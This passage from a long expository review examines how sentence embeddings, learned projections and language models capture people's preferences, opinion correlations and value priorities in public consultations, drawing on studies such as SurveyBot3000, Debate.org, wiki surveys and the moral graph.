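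Misleading wording does seem to help. When trained on different triplets, in which stance and wording went together, and with settings chosen to suit them, the model gained about half as much as it did from hard triplets, reaching 67.0% accuracy on real votes. The agreeing and opposing statements in a hard triplet both contributed. Accuracy on real votes was 66.8% when only the opposing statement was hard, 66.0% when only the agreeing one was, and 68.5% when both were.

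GPT-4o's doubtful labels matter less for training than for the hard-triplet test. Deliberately swapping the two statements in 10% of the training triplets barely changed accuracy on real votes (68.5%), and swapping them in 30% gave 67.8%. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of GPT-4o to write the triplets gave 68.1%, so the method doesn't depend on how one particular language model writes opposing statements.

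The improvement was modest for individual participants. Among the 442 people in the test, the tuned sentence-T5-XL predicted preferences better for 51.6%, worse for 31.2% and equally well for the rest. The average gain was 2.0 percentage points per person, but 3.4 points when each dataset counts equally. Part of the difference comes from the four Polis conversations that together had only 19 test participants. Without them, the average gain per dataset falls to 2.3 points.

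Three of the 11 datasets got worse in the main results: chatbot personalisation (69.7% to 65.9%), universal basic income (69.2% to 61.9%) and, very slightly, the right to assemble (69.9% to 69.5%). When each participant counts equally instead of each triplet, all 11 improved, though chatbot personalisation did so by only 0.4 points. The paper also describes the improvement as statistically significant on 10 datasets in a test on individual triplets. Those 10 include universal basic income and the right to assemble, which got worse in the main results, so a significant difference there may not be a gain. The test per participant is more convincing because triplets from the same person are not independent. In that test, the improvement was clear overall but significant on only five datasets.

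### Why earlier stance training did not transfer

Ghafouri and colleagues had already trained an embedding model on arguments for and against controversial claims, yet it averaged only 58.5% on these votes. It had learned to separate simple opposites. On the model's Hugging Face page, "I love pineapple on pizza" has a similarity of 0.97 to the version with "like" and 0.57 to the version with "hate", in an example that Hugging Face staff member tomaarsen added in *Update safetensors keys; update README usage*.

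The stance-aware model, which scores 58.5%, is an adaptation of all-mpnet-base-v2. That starting model scores 57.8% without tuning and 58.6% with decorrelated preference tuning, so the two methods perform almost equally on it. The tuned sentence-T5-XL scores 68.6%, but most of its ten-point lead over the stance-aware model comes from the choice of starting model. The gap therefore doesn't show that training on real arguments is worse than training on constructed ones.

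One reason neither kind of training helped this model much may be that a vote depends on more than stance. For example, a participant on Remesh may be choosing between two statements that both support campus protests, one of which goes too far for them. Knowing that both statements support the protests doesn't help to rank them. The stance-aware model fell to 36.4% on the chatbot survey, where people rated proposals about how far a chatbot should adapt to its user. These proposals may not divide neatly into arguments for and against a claim.

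That survey had only six statements, so each one appears in a third of the pairs. If training moves one popular statement away from most people's texts, it can reverse many triplets at once. The drop to 36.4% may reflect a few unlucky placements, so it is weak evidence that stance training generally harms predictions.

### Learning a projection from votes

The other method leaves the embedding model unchanged and learns from votes on the topic. Blair and colleagues took the embeddings from untuned sentence-T5-XL, which have 768 coordinates, and learned a linear projection to 20. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, and every text on the topic gets the same weights. The score of statement x for the writer of anchor a is then

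U = −‖Lᵀa − Lᵀx‖²,

where Lᵀ is the table of weights and a and x stand for the embeddings of the two texts. The closer a statement is to the anchor after projection, the higher its score. Training adjusts the weights, again with the Bradley-Terry loss, so that statements a participant preferred score higher than those they rejected.

For the invented privacy embeddings, a suitable projection would keep the coordinate for secrecy or disclosure and drop the one for vocabulary. In the religion example, the learned projection gave the agreeing version a similarity of 0.99 to the original and the reversed version a similarity of −0.74. Ordinary tuning had separated the two versions by only 0.02.

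The projection averaged 77.6% accuracy on votes by participants it had not been trained on, compared with 65.2% for plain cosine and 68.6% for the tuned model. Its accuracy on hard triplets was 81.1%, although its training had included none. On average, about 50 labelled triplets were enough to beat the tuned model, and accuracy levelled off at about 1,000. One person can supply 50 triplets with 15 votes, since approving of seven statements and rejecting eight gives 56 triplets for each text they wrote, but one person's votes would be a poor guide to everyone else's.

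As with the re-weighting for negation, fixed weights cannot add information about a text, so the frozen embedding must already have contained the difference between a statement and its reversal. A more flexible, nonlinear version did worse, scoring 73.5% on real votes and 66.5% on hard triplets, so the useful information seems to be in fairly simple combinations of coordinates.

Part of the 77.6% may reflect how popular the statements were. The test held out participants but not statements, so the projection could learn which statements most people like. In the first abortion survey, everyone rated the same five statements. A baseline that ranked statements by their popularity among the training participants, ignoring what the test participant had written, would help measure this effect, but the paper does not include one. Popularity can't explain the result on hard triplets, however, because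 nobody had voted on those rewritten statements.

Any model that represents preferences as distances also has a theoretical limit on which sets of rankings it can fit. If three statements lie on a line, the middle one can never be the farthest from anyone, so when each of the three is some participant's last choice, no line can represent the group, though a plane can. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* extends such results and finds that, in some situations, almost no set of rankings fits a space with too few dimensions. Even a close approximation of arbitrary rankings may require the number of dimensions to be a substantial fraction of the number of people or statements.

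The projection has 20 dimensions, too few to represent every possible ranking of the 1,274 statements in the discussion of the right to assemble. This limit may not matter much in practice, because real opinions are much less varied than arbitrary rankings and accuracy stopped rising at about 20 dimensions. But a low-dimensional map may still misplace people with unusual combinations of views.

The two methods can also be combined. A projection learned on top of the tuned sentence-T5-XL scored 78.0% on real votes, almost the same as before, and 87.4% on hard triplets. So where votes are available, tuning the model first does little to improve predictions of further votes.

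### Clusters and ratings

A consultation usually needs to group people or statements, and a model can get better at ranking pairs without producing better groups. Blair and colleagues therefore clustered the Remesh participants again, using the tuned model and the projection. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between participants' approval of comments from their own cluster and their approval of other comments, averaged over runs with 3, 5, 8 and 10 clusters.

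| Discussion | Untuned | Tuned | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus protests | 8.4 | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| Foreign intervention | 5.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Right to assemble | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Average | 5.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

Tuning raised the difference from 5.6 to 6.7 points, which means people would approve of about one more comment per hundred from their own cluster, relative to comments from elsewhere. The paper's 95% interval for this gain is 0.4 to 1.8 points, but the calculation treats the 12 combinations of discussion and cluster number as separate observations. They come from only three discussions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

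More surprisingly, the projection's clusters were no better than the tuned model's, even though it predicted votes far better and had learned from votes in the same discussions. On foreign intervention, it did very well with five clusters (11.4 points) and very badly with eight (0.7). Each participant's position is the average of their comments, and averaging may lose much of what the projection recovers. There may also be little room for improvement in some discussions. On the right to assemble, people approved of about 78% of the comments from their own cluster, which left little disagreement to divide them by. Clustering the same participants by their votes would show how large a difference was possible.

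Cosine similarity followed the strength of people's opinions more closely after either correction. For the three social choice surveys, the researchers measured the rank correlation between participants' ratings and cosine similarity, where 1 means that the two rank the items identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

| Survey | Untuned | Tuned | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first group | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
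| Abortion, second group | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Chatbot personalisation | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The projection's figures are probably too favourable, because they cover all the participants in the abortion surveys, including those whose ratings it learned from. The tuned model was not trained on any of these ratings, so its improvement is more reliable. That improvement is also larger than the gains on triplets and clusters would suggest. However, the surveys had long answers and few statements, which may make them easier than an open consultation.

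### The errors that remain

GPT-4o attributed 61% of the tuned model's errors to misleading surface similarity. This fits poorly with the tuned model's 80% accuracy on hard triplets. The constructed examples may not cover the ways real statements mislead a model, or GPT-4o may have chosen the most obvious of the six explanations it was given. The researchers report no human check of its choices.

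Most of the other errors came from too little text (20.5%) or from subtle value distinctions (16.9%), where both statements broadly fitted the person's views but differed in a detail. Someone who wrote "AI should keep what users tell it private" might approve of a rule with an exception for emergencies and reject "My conversations must never be passed on". Better training might help if the person's text contained a clue to that preference, but this example contains none. Blair and colleagues suggest encouraging people to write more or helping them express their preferences. Longer answers would not help where people submit statements they disagree with, as Gelauff suspects some do on Polis.

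The August 2026 work by Sparacino and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent test of the training method. They also trained models on arguments that a language model had reversed, but they measured retrieval, not votes, and the reversed arguments gave their largest model only a small further gain. BGE-Large did poorly in both projects. Its size can't be the whole reason, since e5-large-v2 is about as large and reached 78.7% on hard triplets. Sparacino and colleagues also found topical collapse. The tests on real votes can't show whether the tuned model became worse at telling topics apart, because every triplet in them comes from a single discussion.

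Officials who collect only free text in a consultation can use the tuned model but cannot learn a projection. To learn one, they would have to ask some respondents to vote on a sample of other people's answers. This could be worthwhile because the method needs so few votes.

Blair and colleagues propose using the corrected embeddings to form discussion groups with a mix of views, choose which comments to show people, and notice missing viewpoints. They warn that such an embedding imperfectly represents anyone's considered judgment and "should not be used as a basis for binding decisions". Even the projection, which was trained on votes on the same topic, mispredicted more than one in five of people's preferences between two statements.

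## Can text similarity show which views people hold together across topics?

People's views on different subjects can be linked. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) surveyed 376 Americans and found that those who agreed that the government should prioritise climate change also tended to agree that more guns are bad for society, with a correlation of 0.58. The previous tests couldn't show whether embeddings pick up links like this, because all their votes came from within single discussions. A consultation on a town's future covers many subjects, and its organisers may want to know which wishes come from the same people.

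### Correlation has a sign

The correlation between two statements measures whether people's answers to them go together. If people can only agree or disagree, it is

r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who agree with each statement and p₁₂ is the share who agree with both. If the two answers were unrelated, p₁p₂ of the people would agree with both. The correlation is therefore positive when more people endorse both statements than chance would produce, and negative when fewer do.

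This makes it a good yardstick for preferential similarity, and it also corrects for popularity, which triplet accuracy doesn't. If 90% of people support one statement, 90% support another and the answers are unrelated, 81% support both, but the correlation is 0. (For the same reason, a correlation can't show how much support a statement has.)

The correlation between people's answers to two statements is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Each statement's vector has one coordinate per respondent, equal to that person's answer minus the statement's average answer. Subtracting the average makes below-average answers negative, so two vectors can point in opposite directions. Sentence embeddings hardly ever do, because they also encode general features of language that nearly all sentences share.

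Consider two invented statements that share most of their words:

- A: "AI should keep what users say about crimes private."
- B: "AI should tell the police what users say about crimes."

Suppose their cosine similarity is 0.85 and 100 people answer as follows:

| | Agrees with B | Disagrees with B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with A | 10 | 40 |
| Disagrees with A | 40 | 10 |

Half of the people agree with each statement, so r = (0.10 − 0.25) / 0.25 = −0.6. A program that merges statements with a similarity above 0.8 would put A and B in one cluster and report average support of 50%. It would report the same 50% if 40 people agreed with both statements, 40 with neither and 10 with each one alone, which is a correlation of +0.6. The cluster would then be a reasonable summary of a view that about half the people hold. In the table, however, 80 people agree with exactly one of the two statements.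 Averaging gives each of them a score of one half, which makes opponents look like moderates who agree with each other.

Text similarity can also miss views that people hold together. "Police should need a warrant to search a phone" shares few words with A, but its correlation with A could easily be +0.6.

### Reversed items

Personality questionnaires are useful for testing this because their designers mix items worded in opposite directions. Agreeing with "I am the life of the party" indicates extraversion, while agreeing with "I keep in the background" indicates the reverse. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) found that all-mpnet-base-v2 gave the first item a slightly higher similarity to the second (0.35) than to "I make friends easily" (0.32), which also indicates extraversion.

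A much larger and more recent model has the same problem. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, embedded a 50-item questionnaire with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and compared the similarities with the answers of 874,434 people. The questionnaire covers the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), and 18 of its items are reversed. All 1,225 pairs had positive cosines, from 0.39 to 0.94. Pairs of opposite items about the same trait averaged 0.58, and pairs about different traits averaged 0.57. People answer the opposite items in opposite ways, so the strongest disagreements in the data are lost when these pairs score about the same as unrelated ones.

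The embeddings also grouped some items by phrasing. Yanitski and Westbury used factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions that account for the similarities, and one of their five factors collected ten reversed items from four different traits. These included items about not talking much, not being interested in other people and not being interested in abstract ideas. In a consultation, the equivalent would be a cluster of people who all say they don't want something, even if they are rejecting different things.

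Several fixes try to supply the missing sign:

| Method | Correlation with the pattern in people's raw answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.46 |
| Multiply the embeddings of reversed items by −1 | 0.44 |
| Subtract the average embedding of all items | 0.49 |
| Have a model read both items and judge whether one contradicts the other | 0.56 |

Multiplying a reversed item's embedding by −1 reverses everything in it, including the features that all sentences share. Every cosine was positive before this change, so each reversed item then had a negative cosine with every item that wasn't reversed, even those about unrelated traits. The method also requires a list of which items are reversed, which a consultation doesn't have.

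Subtracting the average works without such a list. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* for a questionnaire with 57 items covering 19 human values, such as hedonism and societal security. Some of these values conflict, so people who care most about conformity, for example, tend to care less about independence. With the best of five models, similarities between the values explained 55% of the variation in the correlations between people's answers, pooled from 49 countries. This is the most encouraging result for value statements, though each value was the average of three carefully written items, and the models may have been trained on the questionnaire because it is available online.

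However, a negative similarity after this subtraction is weak evidence of opposition. The adjusted embeddings add up to zero, so some pairs must have negative similarity in any set of differing texts, even if all the writers agree. Pellert and colleagues also leave the problem of reversed items unsolved.

Another workaround is to reword the texts before embedding them. *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales* (2026) used ChatGPT to rewrite reversed items in positive form. That is fine for a questionnaire whose scoring is known, but doing it to consultation responses would make opponents look like supporters unless the software recorded every reversal.

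The best method in the table scores a pair of items without using embeddings. It subtracts the probability that the items contradict each other from the probability that one follows from the other. It gave a score of −1.00 to the pair about being the life of the party and not talking a lot. But this method reveals little about which views on climate change and guns people hold together, since a statement about one neither implies nor contradicts a statement about the other.

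### Training on the correlations themselves

Hommel and Arslan instead trained an embedding model to predict correlations. Their model, SurveyBot3000, starts from all-mpnet-base-v2 and goes through two rounds of fine-tuning.

The first round of training teaches the model about opposites. The researchers took about 570,000 sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and calculated each pair's similarity with the original model. For contradictions, they made that number negative. "The moon is shining" and "it is a sunny day" had a similarity of 0.46, so the new target was −0.46. Such targets are much more demanding than those in ordinary contrastive training.

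In the second round, the researchers trained the model on correlations between people's answers to survey items, collected from 29 public data repositories. They trained it to make the cosine similarity of each pair of items match the pair's correlation, partly to stop irrelevant words from affecting the score. The original model had rated "I often feel blue" about as similar to an item on forgetting to put things away, which also contains "often", as to one on life lacking direction.

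The test on new data was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected the data. Hommel and Arslan recruited 470 Americans and kept 387 after removing careless respondents. The planned exclusion rules would have left only 136, but the results barely changed under different rules. Across the 30,135 pairs formed from 246 items, SurveyBot3000's predictions correlated at 0.59 with the real correlations, after adjustment for sampling error, compared with 0.33 for the untuned model.

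Squaring these figures gives the share of variation explained, about 35% and 11%. The tuned model's average error was 0.17 on the correlation scale. An accuracy of 0.59 and an error of 0.17 imply that guessing the same average correlation for every pair would give an error of about 0.21, so the model's predictions for single pairs are still rough. Its predictions are much better for whole questionnaires, with an accuracy of 0.84, because there the model averages several items on each subject and uses the scoring key to reverse some of them.

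Two of the results matter particularly for value statements. The model was least accurate on attitude items, which are the closest of the five kinds tested to what people write in a consultation. Its accuracy was 0.34 among attitude items, compared with 0.75 among items about work. Hommel and Arslan point out that attitudes correlate more weakly in general, which leaves less variation to predict, and the model's average error on them was middling. The model also got the sign wrong for 19% of the correlations it predicted to be positive and 16% of those it predicted to be negative. Correcting every sign by hand would have raised the unadjusted accuracy from 0.57 to 0.68.

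Vuorre (2025), *Using large language models to predict relationships among survey scales and items*, recommends the study, but in the accompanying reviews, reviewers questioned whether the model relies on meaning alone. It may also have learned which items appear together in online studies and item collections. Residents' own sentences don't appear in such collections, so a model that depended on items appearing together would do worse on them.

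### Learning from positions on a debate site

Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, used data from Debate.org, which covers a much wider range of subjects. Its users took sides in debates about anything from abortion to whether Batman could beat Spiderman. The dataset contained 197,306 positions by 40,280 users on 59,986 debate titles. The researchers turned each position into a sentence that began "I agree with the following" or "I disagree with the following", followed by the debate title.

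They fine-tuned a sentence embedding model on triplets of beliefs. Each triplet contained an anchor belief, a preferred belief held by someone who also held the anchor, and a rejected belief that was either the opposite of the anchor or common among people who held that opposite. Training could therefore move two beliefs with no words in common closer together if the same people held them.

Tuning raised accuracy on new triplets from 37.6% to 67.4%. The untuned model scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because an anchor and its opposite differ only in the word "agree" or "disagree". The tuned model scored 94.6% on the triplets it was trained on, so much of what it learned did not carry over to new ones.

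The tuning reorganised the embedding space across topics. Belief in God and opposition to abortion mostly ended up on one side of its main axis, with disbelief and support for abortion rights on the other. When Lee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each user's beliefs, Democrats and Republicans formed visibly separate groups, which they did not do with the untuned model.

Predicting what a particular person would say in a new debate was much harder. The method took the user's average position and chose whichever side of the new debate was closer:

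| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 59.0% |
| Untuned model | 56.5% |
| Always choosing the more common side | 53.2% |

Some of the untuned model's small advantage over the last row may come from wording rather than values. If someone usually votes in favour, most of the sentences averaged to represent them begin with "I agree", which would bring that average closer to the "agree" version of any new title.

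The predictions were better for people with a long voting history, and better on religion and philosophy than on sports and games. They also depended on how clearly the distances favoured one side, which Lee and colleagues measured as

d* = (distance to farther side − distance to closer side) / distance to closer side.

When d* was near 0, people chose the closer side about half the time. When it was 1.5, meaning one side was two and a half times as far away as the other, they nearly always chose the closer one. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with d*, so the overall accuracy of 59% implies that d* was typically only about 0.3. The model can make confident predictions for some people on some subjects, but in most cases it does little better than chance.

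### Language models and dissimilar statements

Large language models are trained on a lot of text about who believes what, and they can use it to relate two statements without placing them near each other. Ma and Powell tested this with 64 statements on a wide range of American issues. They told GPT-4o how a person had answered one statement, asked it to predict that person's answer to another, and repeated this for all five possible answers and every pair of statements. They then used the predictions to estimate the correlation for each pair.

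These estimates correlated at 0.77 with the real correlations in a sample of 376 people. The correlation was still 0.72 among pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.20, so the result does not depend on similar wording. Cosine similarity itself, from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, correlated at only 0.33 with the strength of the real associations, even ignoring sign.

However, GPT-4o greatly exaggerated the correlations. The real ones ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while its estimates clustered near −1 and 1. This is partly because the method uses one prediction for each possible answer, which leaves out the variation between people who gave the same answer. If GPT-4o predicts 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 as the given answer goes from 1 to 5, the estimated correlation is 0.87, even though the prediction rises by only one point. The estimates are therefore useful for ranking pairs and finding their direction,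 but not for measuring how closely two views go together.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, found something similar with personality. They gave language models the answers of 816 Chinese participants to 20 Big Five items and had the models predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires. The correlations between traits in the predicted answers explained more than 89% of the variation in the real correlations. A simpler method that weighted each person's answers by the semantic similarity between items explained 52%, even though the researchers themselves reversed its predictions for reversed items. The language models also exaggerated the correlations. With Gemini 2.5, a real correlation of 0.40 typically came out as about 0.57.

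Even with good estimates of how views go together in a population, models predict individuals' answers poorly. When Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o a person's real answers to three statements similar to a target statement, it predicted the person's exact answer to the target 43.5% of the time. With three dissimilar statements, chosen because they correlated most strongly with the target in the human data, it was right 40.4% of the time. Chance was 29.4%. A statistical model trained on the participants' own answers reached only 47.7% and 44.4%, respectively, which suggests that a person's answers to three other statements are not enough to predict the next one reliably.

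On Debate.org, too, users' earlier positions helped language models predict their later ones hardly more than a short demographic profile did. *A Benchmark for Zero-Shot Belief Inference in Large Language Models* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small and medium-sized models. It removed any earlier position with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the one being predicted, so the models could not succeed by finding a near-copy. The average F score over the two sides was 50.5 with no information about the user, 56.0 with demographic details alone (including politics and religion), 56.5 with earlier positions alone (about 16 per user on average), and 57.8 with both.

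### What requires data about people

Text alone can show what statements are about and, with a suitable model, whether they contradict each other. It can also suggest which general values people tend to hold together, and a language model can suggest the same for political views. These suggestions are most reliable for patterns that are widespread and often written about.

But a correlation describes a particular population. In the United States, views on guns and climate change are correlated largely because both follow the same political divide. In a country whose parties don't disagree about guns, agreement with the same two sentences could have a correlation near zero, but their embeddings would not change. The Debate.org data are also mainly American, so a model tuned on them would apply American patterns of opinion to a Japanese prefecture's consultation. Nobody can tell from the texts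 whether the residents who want online forms also want more nurseries.

To find out which views people hold together, organisers need a vote matrix in which the same people vote on several statements. The sample can be small. For two unrelated statements, a random sample of about 35 people gives a correlation with a typical error of 0.17, the same as SurveyBot3000's average error. With 100 people, the typical error falls to 0.10.

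## Can similarity reveal conflicting priorities?

A vote matrix shows disagreement only if people vote differently. Most people would probably agree with both "AI should keep what users tell it private" (statement 1) and "AI should alert someone when a user plans violence" (statement 4). But they may disagree about which comes first when the two conflict, such as when a user tells an AI system about a planned attack.

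Suppose 100 people endorse both statements. If a user reveals a plan for violence, 60 would want the system to alert someone and 40 would want it to keep the plan secret. Before anyone mentions such a case, each person writes one sentence about AI. Half happen to write about privacy and half about preventing violence.

| Method | Result | What it shows about the order |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster report | Two themes, privacy and preventing violence, with 50 texts each | Nothing |
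| Approval count | 100 approve of statement 1 and 100 approve of statement 4 | Nothing |
| Pairwise comparison | 60 put preventing violence first and 40 put privacy first | The 60–40 split |

Everyone who wrote about privacy also wants to prevent violence, and many of them may put preventing violence first, but a reader could easily mistake the two themes in the cluster report for two camps of equal size. The approval count is accurate, but it would be the same whether people split 40 to 60 or 100 to 0 on which value matters more. Correlation doesn't reveal the split either. When everyone agrees with both statements, the numerator and denominator of the formula are both zero, so the correlation is undefined.

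Approval votes can reveal how people rank two conflicting values if a statement ranks them. If someone had submitted "AI should break a confidence to prevent violence", 60 people would have agreed and 40 disagreed. But someone first has to think of the conflict and write a statement about it.

### Could a program find the order in the text?

There are three reasons to doubt that text similarity can reveal priorities. First, similarity is symmetric, so it doesn't show which of two values takes priority. Second, values often conflict only in situations that the statements don't mention. Third, people may not write down how they rank their values unless someone asks.

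The cosine of a with b equals the cosine of b with a, so the similarity between statements 1 and 4 can't show which has priority. A program could still rank statements from their embeddings by giving each one a score, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ, with weights learned from people's choices, and putting the statement with the higher score first. The same weights would give all 100 people the same order, so the program would also need information about each person to give them different orders.

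A similarity test could also compare a person's text with two sentences, "Privacy should come before safety" and "Safety should come before privacy". These contain the same words, so a measure that only counts words gives them a similarity of 1. Embedding models respond to word order, but in the earlier test across more than 275 languages, they had more trouble with sentences that swapped who did what to whom than with explicit negation. The symmetry of similarity scores therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to detect which value a person puts first.

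The missing situation is a bigger problem. Statement 1 doesn't name a situation, and statement 4 names one, a user who plans violence, but doesn't mention privacy. How people order their priorities may also depend on the details. Someone might want an AI system to ignore an angry remark but report a plan with a date and a target. A program that correctly learned this person's general order could still get a particular case wrong.

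Some people say which value they put first without being asked. A language model could extract the priority from a sentence like "Privacy matters, but not when lives are at stake." Consultations that ask for reasons should get more sentences like this. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses one such consultation, on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policy options and could explain each allocation. They wrote 3,229 explanations, but 500 of the participants wrote none.

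The team estimated each person's ranking of values from their points, their explanations or both. Points alone are ambiguous, since someone may support subsidies for solar panels to protect the environment or to save money. When a person's points suggested one value but their explanation mentioned only another, some methods gave priority to the explanation. Dealing with these inconsistencies brought the estimates closer to those of human evaluators.

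That is some evidence that explanations contain information about priorities. But the evaluators were also estimating, so the test doesn't show how well the methods match participants' own rankings. The approach also assumes that people mention the values that mattered most in their choice, but someone who takes privacy for granted may not mention it. Liscio and colleagues suggest asking for clarification, starting with the people whose points and explanations differ most. In their experiment, choosing people this way worked about as well as standard methods.

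### A theory of which values conflict

A model might not need to know how each person ranks their values if it could learn typical trade-offs. The best-known theory of these trade-offs comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined values as goals that apply across situations and vary in importance. *Whose Values?* (2025) recounts that he originally identified 10 values from the answers of 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. A refined version of the theory has 19 values and drew on 6,059 participants in 10 countries.

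The theory arranges the values in a circle. Neighbours, such as achievement and power, have compatible motives, so people who care about one tend to care about the other. Values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, turned this into predicted similarities. They used a version with 20 values, so neighbours are 18 degrees apart and the prediction for two values k steps apart is

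cos(k × 18°).

This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for values ten steps apart, on opposite sides of the circle.

Applying the circle to real statements requires some guesswork about motives. Privacy plausibly belongs with self-direction. Wanting to prevent violence for the sake of public order belongs with security, which is roughly opposite self-direction. Wanting to prevent it out of concern for everyone's welfare belongs with universalism, which is next to self-direction. The same statement about preventing violence could therefore express a value that conflicts with privacy or one that is compatible with it.

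There is fairly good evidence that sentence embeddings can reproduce the circle, at least for questionnaire items. Pellert and colleagues, who obtained negative similarities by subtracting the average embedding, also mapped the 19 values, placing more similar ones closer together. The values formed a rough circle, with universalism opposite power and self-direction opposite conformity. They then rotated and reflected this map to match one made from people's answers. The two maps scored 0.88 on one axis and 0.82 on the other, where 1 is a perfect match, though fitting one map to the other somewhat inflates these figures.

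Abootorabi and colleagues looked for the circle in the internal activations of language models, which are related to sentence embeddings but not the same. In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the raw activations had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the theory's predictions. The team then extracted a direction for each value, mostly by contrasting answers that expressed the value with neutral answers, and the best method reached a correlation of 0.51. In the instruction-trained version of the model, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.33. As with negation, a model can contain more of the relevant structure than a direct comparison shows.

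*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) and *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) also found roughly circular arrangements of values inside trained models.

But the circle describes which values compete, and people who agree on that can still rank them differently. All 100 people in the example could recognise the same conflict, with 60 ranking the values one way and 40 the other. A model that had also learned the typical ranking would assign the majority's ranking to everyone and be wrong about 40 people.

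People also combine values that the theory treats as opposites, so *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), which uses the circle to help detect values in text, penalises opposing labels but doesn't forbid them. In a consultation, the circle might be most useful for choosing which pairs of popular values to ask people to rank.

### Asking people to choose between two ideas

Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, describe a simple way to ask people about their priorities. On their website, All Our Ideas, a respondent sees two ideas and picks the better one, for as many pairs as they like. They can also answer "I can't decide" or add an idea for others to judge. Having to choose prevents people from rating every idea equally, which matters when a government can't afford them all.

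Each idea gets a score from 0 to 100, the estimated chance that it would beat a randomly chosen idea for a randomly chosen respondent. The website uses a quick approximation:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2).

If the 100 people in the example compared only privacy and preventing violence, preventing violence would win 60 times and lose 40, for a score of 6,100/102, or about 60.

New York City used the method in 2010 and 2011 to collect ideas for its sustainability plan, and the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, used it to collect ideas about education:

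| | New York City | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,436 | 1,668 |
| Responses | 31,893 | 28,852 |
| Ideas at the start | 25 | 60 |
| Ideas submitted by respondents | 464 | 534 |
| Of these, accepted by the organisers | 244 | 231 |
| Top ten ideas that came from respondents | 8 | 7 |

The organisers rejected inappropriate and duplicate ideas, so the method didn't rely on text similarity to merge duplicates. A respondent submitted New York's highest-scoring idea, which was to protect the city's drinking water by banning fracking in its watershed. Officials said they would have written only "protect the watershed". The respondent's version names a particular threat, so it shows more clearly what voters wanted.

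An average score can hide disagreement, since an idea might score 50 because everyone finds it middling or because half of the respondents always choose it and half never do. Salganik and Levy's full statistical model could distinguish these cases because it estimates how much each respondent values each idea. But New York's 269 ideas form 36,046 pairs, more than the number of responses, so the model has to infer most results from other comparisons. Officials who care about a particular conflict would do better to ask everyone about it directly.

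Questions that ask people to choose between values should describe the situation in which those values conflict. New York City asked people which of two ideas was better for the city. One pair was opening schoolyards as playgrounds and planting trees where asthma rates were high. These compete for money, but a city could do both, so a preference for one is weak evidence of what should happen when two values can't both be served.

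Neither survey used a random sample, so the scores describe only the people who took part. Salganik and Levy also leave it to future work to check whether people answer the same pair the same way twice, and whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that averaging or clustering embedded values loses information about which value is useful in which situation. They instead propose a moral graph, a network in which an arrow from one value to another means that people consider the second wiser in a given context.

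They tested it on 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three requests to a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply, and turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to when choosing what to do.

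Merging similar cards took three steps. Software first used embeddings of these lists, without the cards' titles, to find existing cards close to the new one. GPT-4 then checked whether any of them could be the same value. To count as the same, two cards had to direct attention to exactly the same things, and one card's author had to feel that the other card fully captured what they cared about. Finally, the participant saw the existing card and said how well it represented them. When asked afterwards, 95% of participants felt that their merged card represented them well. Embedding similarity only proposed candidates, so either later step could still rule out a false match.

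To put the values in order, GPT-4 wrote stories in which someone moved from one value to another. In one, a person who had tried to instil discipline in a child came to think that igniting the child's curiosity was a better way to reach the same goal. Participants read three such stories and said whether the person had become wiser. The paper defines value A as wiser than value B in a context if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there. This could be because A clarifies what really mattered about B, or because A balances B with other important values. If a majority agreed that a person who moved from B to A had become wiser, the graph gained an arrow from B to A.

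The result had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop. In about 4% of cases, the researchers left out a conflict because they could not resolve it. Participants also saw their own value beside one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89% said their value's position was fair.

The near-absence of cycles is weaker evidence of a shared order than it seems. The graph is sparse, with about 100 arrows among the 3,570 possible pairs of 85 values. GPT-4 selected the pairs and wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants. Participants judged three stories each, which gives at most 1,500 judgments, or about 15 per arrow.

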